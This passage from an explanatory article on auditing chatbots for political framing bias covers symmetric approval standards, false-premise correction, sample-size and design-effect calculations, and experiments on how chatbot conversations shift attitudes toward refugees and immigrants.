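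Stray and colleagues propose a different standard, in which the best answer wins as much approval as possible from both sides, and wins it equally. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. When the researchers asked the same model for one short paragraph from each side, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68.

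People from both sides rate the same answer in this test, so it would probably expose Model B, whose left-worded answers should appeal more to the left. But the test could miss a frame that both paragraphs share. For example, the invented Swedish answer presented asylum seekers as dangerous in both of its arguments.

### Does symmetry reward false claims?

A common objection to symmetrical standards is that the two sides may not be equally accurate. For example, Trump's claim that Haitians in Springfield were eating pets was false, and a chatbot that gave the claim and its denial equal space and care would mislead its readers.

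The objection holds against any standard that requires equal outcomes. Suppose 100 left-worded and 100 right-worded questions each contain a factual premise, and more of the right-worded premises happen to be false. With other questions, more of the left-worded premises could be false.

| | Left-worded | Right-worded |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 10 | 30 |
| Premises that Model D corrects | 10 | 30 |
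| Premises that Model E corrects | 20 | 20 |

Model D corrects every false premise and no true ones, yet it contradicts questions in right-wing wording three times as often as questions in left-wing wording. Model E contradicts both equally, but to do so it has to dispute at least ten true premises in the left-wing questions and leave at least ten false ones uncorrected in the right-wing questions.

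The best reply is to require the same rule for both sides, not the same result. The auditor would measure the share of each side's false premises that the model corrects and the share of each side's true premises that it wrongly disputes. Model D corrects 100% of the false premises and disputes 0% of the true ones on both sides, so it is perfectly symmetrical by this measure. OpenAI's scoring partly allows for this, because it penalises language that dismisses a user's viewpoint only when the language goes beyond factual disagreement.

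This reply works only for claims that someone can check. Stray and colleagues limited their study to disputes over values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Readers don't always separate the two. Some participants criticised balanced answers as false both-sides-ism, and one objected that school vouchers have no second side. Whether to have school vouchers is a policy choice that a fact-checker couldn't settle.

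Fact-checkers can also be biased. An auditor could have people from both parties check each premise independently and put the ones they disagree on in a separate category. If many premises end up there, the fidelity score covers only the easy cases.

Symmetry also has practical value for someone who cares only about accuracy. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions through conversation. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on average. Among people who had first read a strong warning that the chatbot was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller effect. The experiment tested a warning rather than actual bias, but it suggests that a chatbot with a reputation for taking sides will be worse at correcting people on the other side.

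### How many questions the audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a difference between threat frames in 30% of answers to one wording and 40% of answers to the other. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers needed per wording:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. With shares of 0.30 and 0.40, this is

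n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

*evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation automatically.

Running 71 questions five times each would produce 355 answers, but they wouldn't be independent. If a chatbot uses a threat frame in its first answer to a question, it will probably use one in the next. The number of answers has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

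design effect = 1 + (runs per question − 1) × correlation between runs

With five runs per question and a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The auditor needs about 1,200 answers per wording (353 × 3.4), or 240 questions run five times each.

The correlation could well be higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.744. With a correlation of 0.744, the audit would need about 281 questions. Correlations for whether a program works may not apply to how an answer frames refugees, so the auditor should estimate the correlation from a pilot with two or three runs per question.

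Adding new questions usually helps more than repeating runs. With one run per question, the auditor needs 353 questions. Five runs reduce that to 240, and even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 353 × 0.6, or about 212. Repeating runs still makes sense if good questions are expensive to write. With a correlation of 0.6, five runs are the best choice under Zhou and colleagues' cost formula when writing a new question pair costs about 38 times as much as collecting and coding another run of it.

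The size of the gap matters even more:

| Threat frames in the two wordings | Independent answers per wording | Questions, each run five times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% (Model B) | About 29 | About 20 |
| 30% and 40% | About 353 | About 240 |
| 30% and 35% | About 1,370 | About 930 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. An audit with 50 questions could easily detect the gap in Model B but would probably miss a gap of ten points.

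The auditor can save some of this effort by comparing the two wordings question by question. A question about crime will attract more threat frames than one about schools in either wording, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, and the logic is the same for two wordings. If the results for the two wordings have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half, and about 120 questions would do instead of 240. (Miller's own example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

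Questions about the same topic aren't fully independent either. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test. If the 240 questions include 40 variations on housing, the auditor should treat those 40 as a group.

Chance differences between the wordings also raise the distance, because it can't be negative. Even if Model A really gave both sides the same mix, it would score about 4 on average with 353 independent answers per wording, and about 11 with 50. To see how much of a score is due to chance, the auditor can randomly swap the left and right labels within question pairs, recalculate the distance, and repeat a thousand times. Only a score higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones is evidence of a real difference.

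Having a judge model label each answer many times won't make up for a small sample. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

An audit of ten chatbots and three frames involves 30 comparisons, and at a 5% error rate one or two will look significant by chance. *evalci* can correct for this, as long as the auditor includes every comparison, not just the interesting ones.

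### How large a gap matters

A large enough audit can detect a two-point gap, but a gap that small may have no practical effect. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much a chatbot's framing can change attitudes to refugees and immigrants, though the researchers in both studies set out to change those attitudes.

Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, ran three experiments with 1,358 people in total. Participants talked to an open-weight model from OpenAI in one of four ways. They imagined being a refugee in a 12-round role-play, talked about refugees' feelings, answered questions about their own beliefs, or heard corrections of common misconceptions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The table shows how much more support for refugees rose than in the control group, in points on a 100-point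 scale:

| Conversation | United Kingdom | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 9.7 | 12.6 |
| Empathy | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Interview about own beliefs | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Factual corrections | 1.1 (not significant) | 6.9 |

The role-play also raised support for policies that help refugees, by 5.7 points in the UK and 6.0 in Kenya. But none of the conversations significantly changed people's perceptions of refugees. The perception questions included whether refugees are a burden and whether they are to blame for crime, which are close to threat frames.

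In the third experiment, the researchers asked again after two weeks. Support for refugees was still 5.9 points higher in the role-play group than in the control group, but neither this nor any other effect was statistically significant by then.

Unlike an ordinary chatbot answer, all four of these conversations aimed to raise support, although the model was instructed not to persuade in the empathy and interview conversations. The short factual flyer that another group read, about the wars that drive people from their homes, is closer to an ordinary answer. In the UK, the role-play raised support 7.5 points more than the flyer did and 9.7 points more than the chat about pets did, which implies that the flyer raised support only about two points more than the chat. The empathy conversation did not raise support significantly more than the flyer did.

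In the other study, *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had 658 white, non-Latino Americans talk to GPT-4o for five rounds. They told the model to persuade participants that Latin American immigrants share a common American identity, have a dual identity as both Latin American and American, or are a separate group with potentially incompatible values. A control group discussed technology.

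The common and dual identity conversations made people see the immigrants less as a separate group, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Participants were no more willing than the control group to give money or goods, and no more likely to sign up for emails from organisations that help immigrants. Willingness to take political action was higher after the common identity conversation, but the overall test across the four groups was not significant.

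The separate identity conversation, which comes closest to a threat frame, had no significant effect on any of these measures compared with the control group. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to build a boundary in five rounds than to loosen one. Many participants may also have heard such arguments so often that the chatbot added nothing. One conversation with one older model is too little evidence to show that threat frames are harmless.

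A chatbot can affect people's attitudes without being told to persuade. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four debated topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either harms or benefits. People who saw a summary expressed attitudes and policy support closer to its position than people who saw none. This setting is closer to how people normally encounter a chatbot's frames, though the study wasn't about refugees.

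The British results allow a rough estimate of how Model B's use of victim frames might affect support. Model B uses these frames in 60% of its left-worded answers and 35% of its right-worded ones. If every victim-framed answer had the full effect of the empathy conversation, the 25-point gap would change average support by 0.25 × 3.6, or 0.9 points out of 100. A single short answer would probably have less effect than six rounds of conversation, though months of regular use might have more. The estimate leaves out Model B's 30-point gap in threat frames because the British experiments did not test a conversation that presents refugees as dangerous.

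None of these experiments supplies a threshold for a harmful gap, so the auditor has to choose one and publish it before collecting any answers. The report should give a margin of error with each gap. Suppose the threshold is ten points and the audit finds a gap of four, with a margin of seven either way. The true gap could be from −3 to 11, so the auditor can't yet say the chatbot passed.
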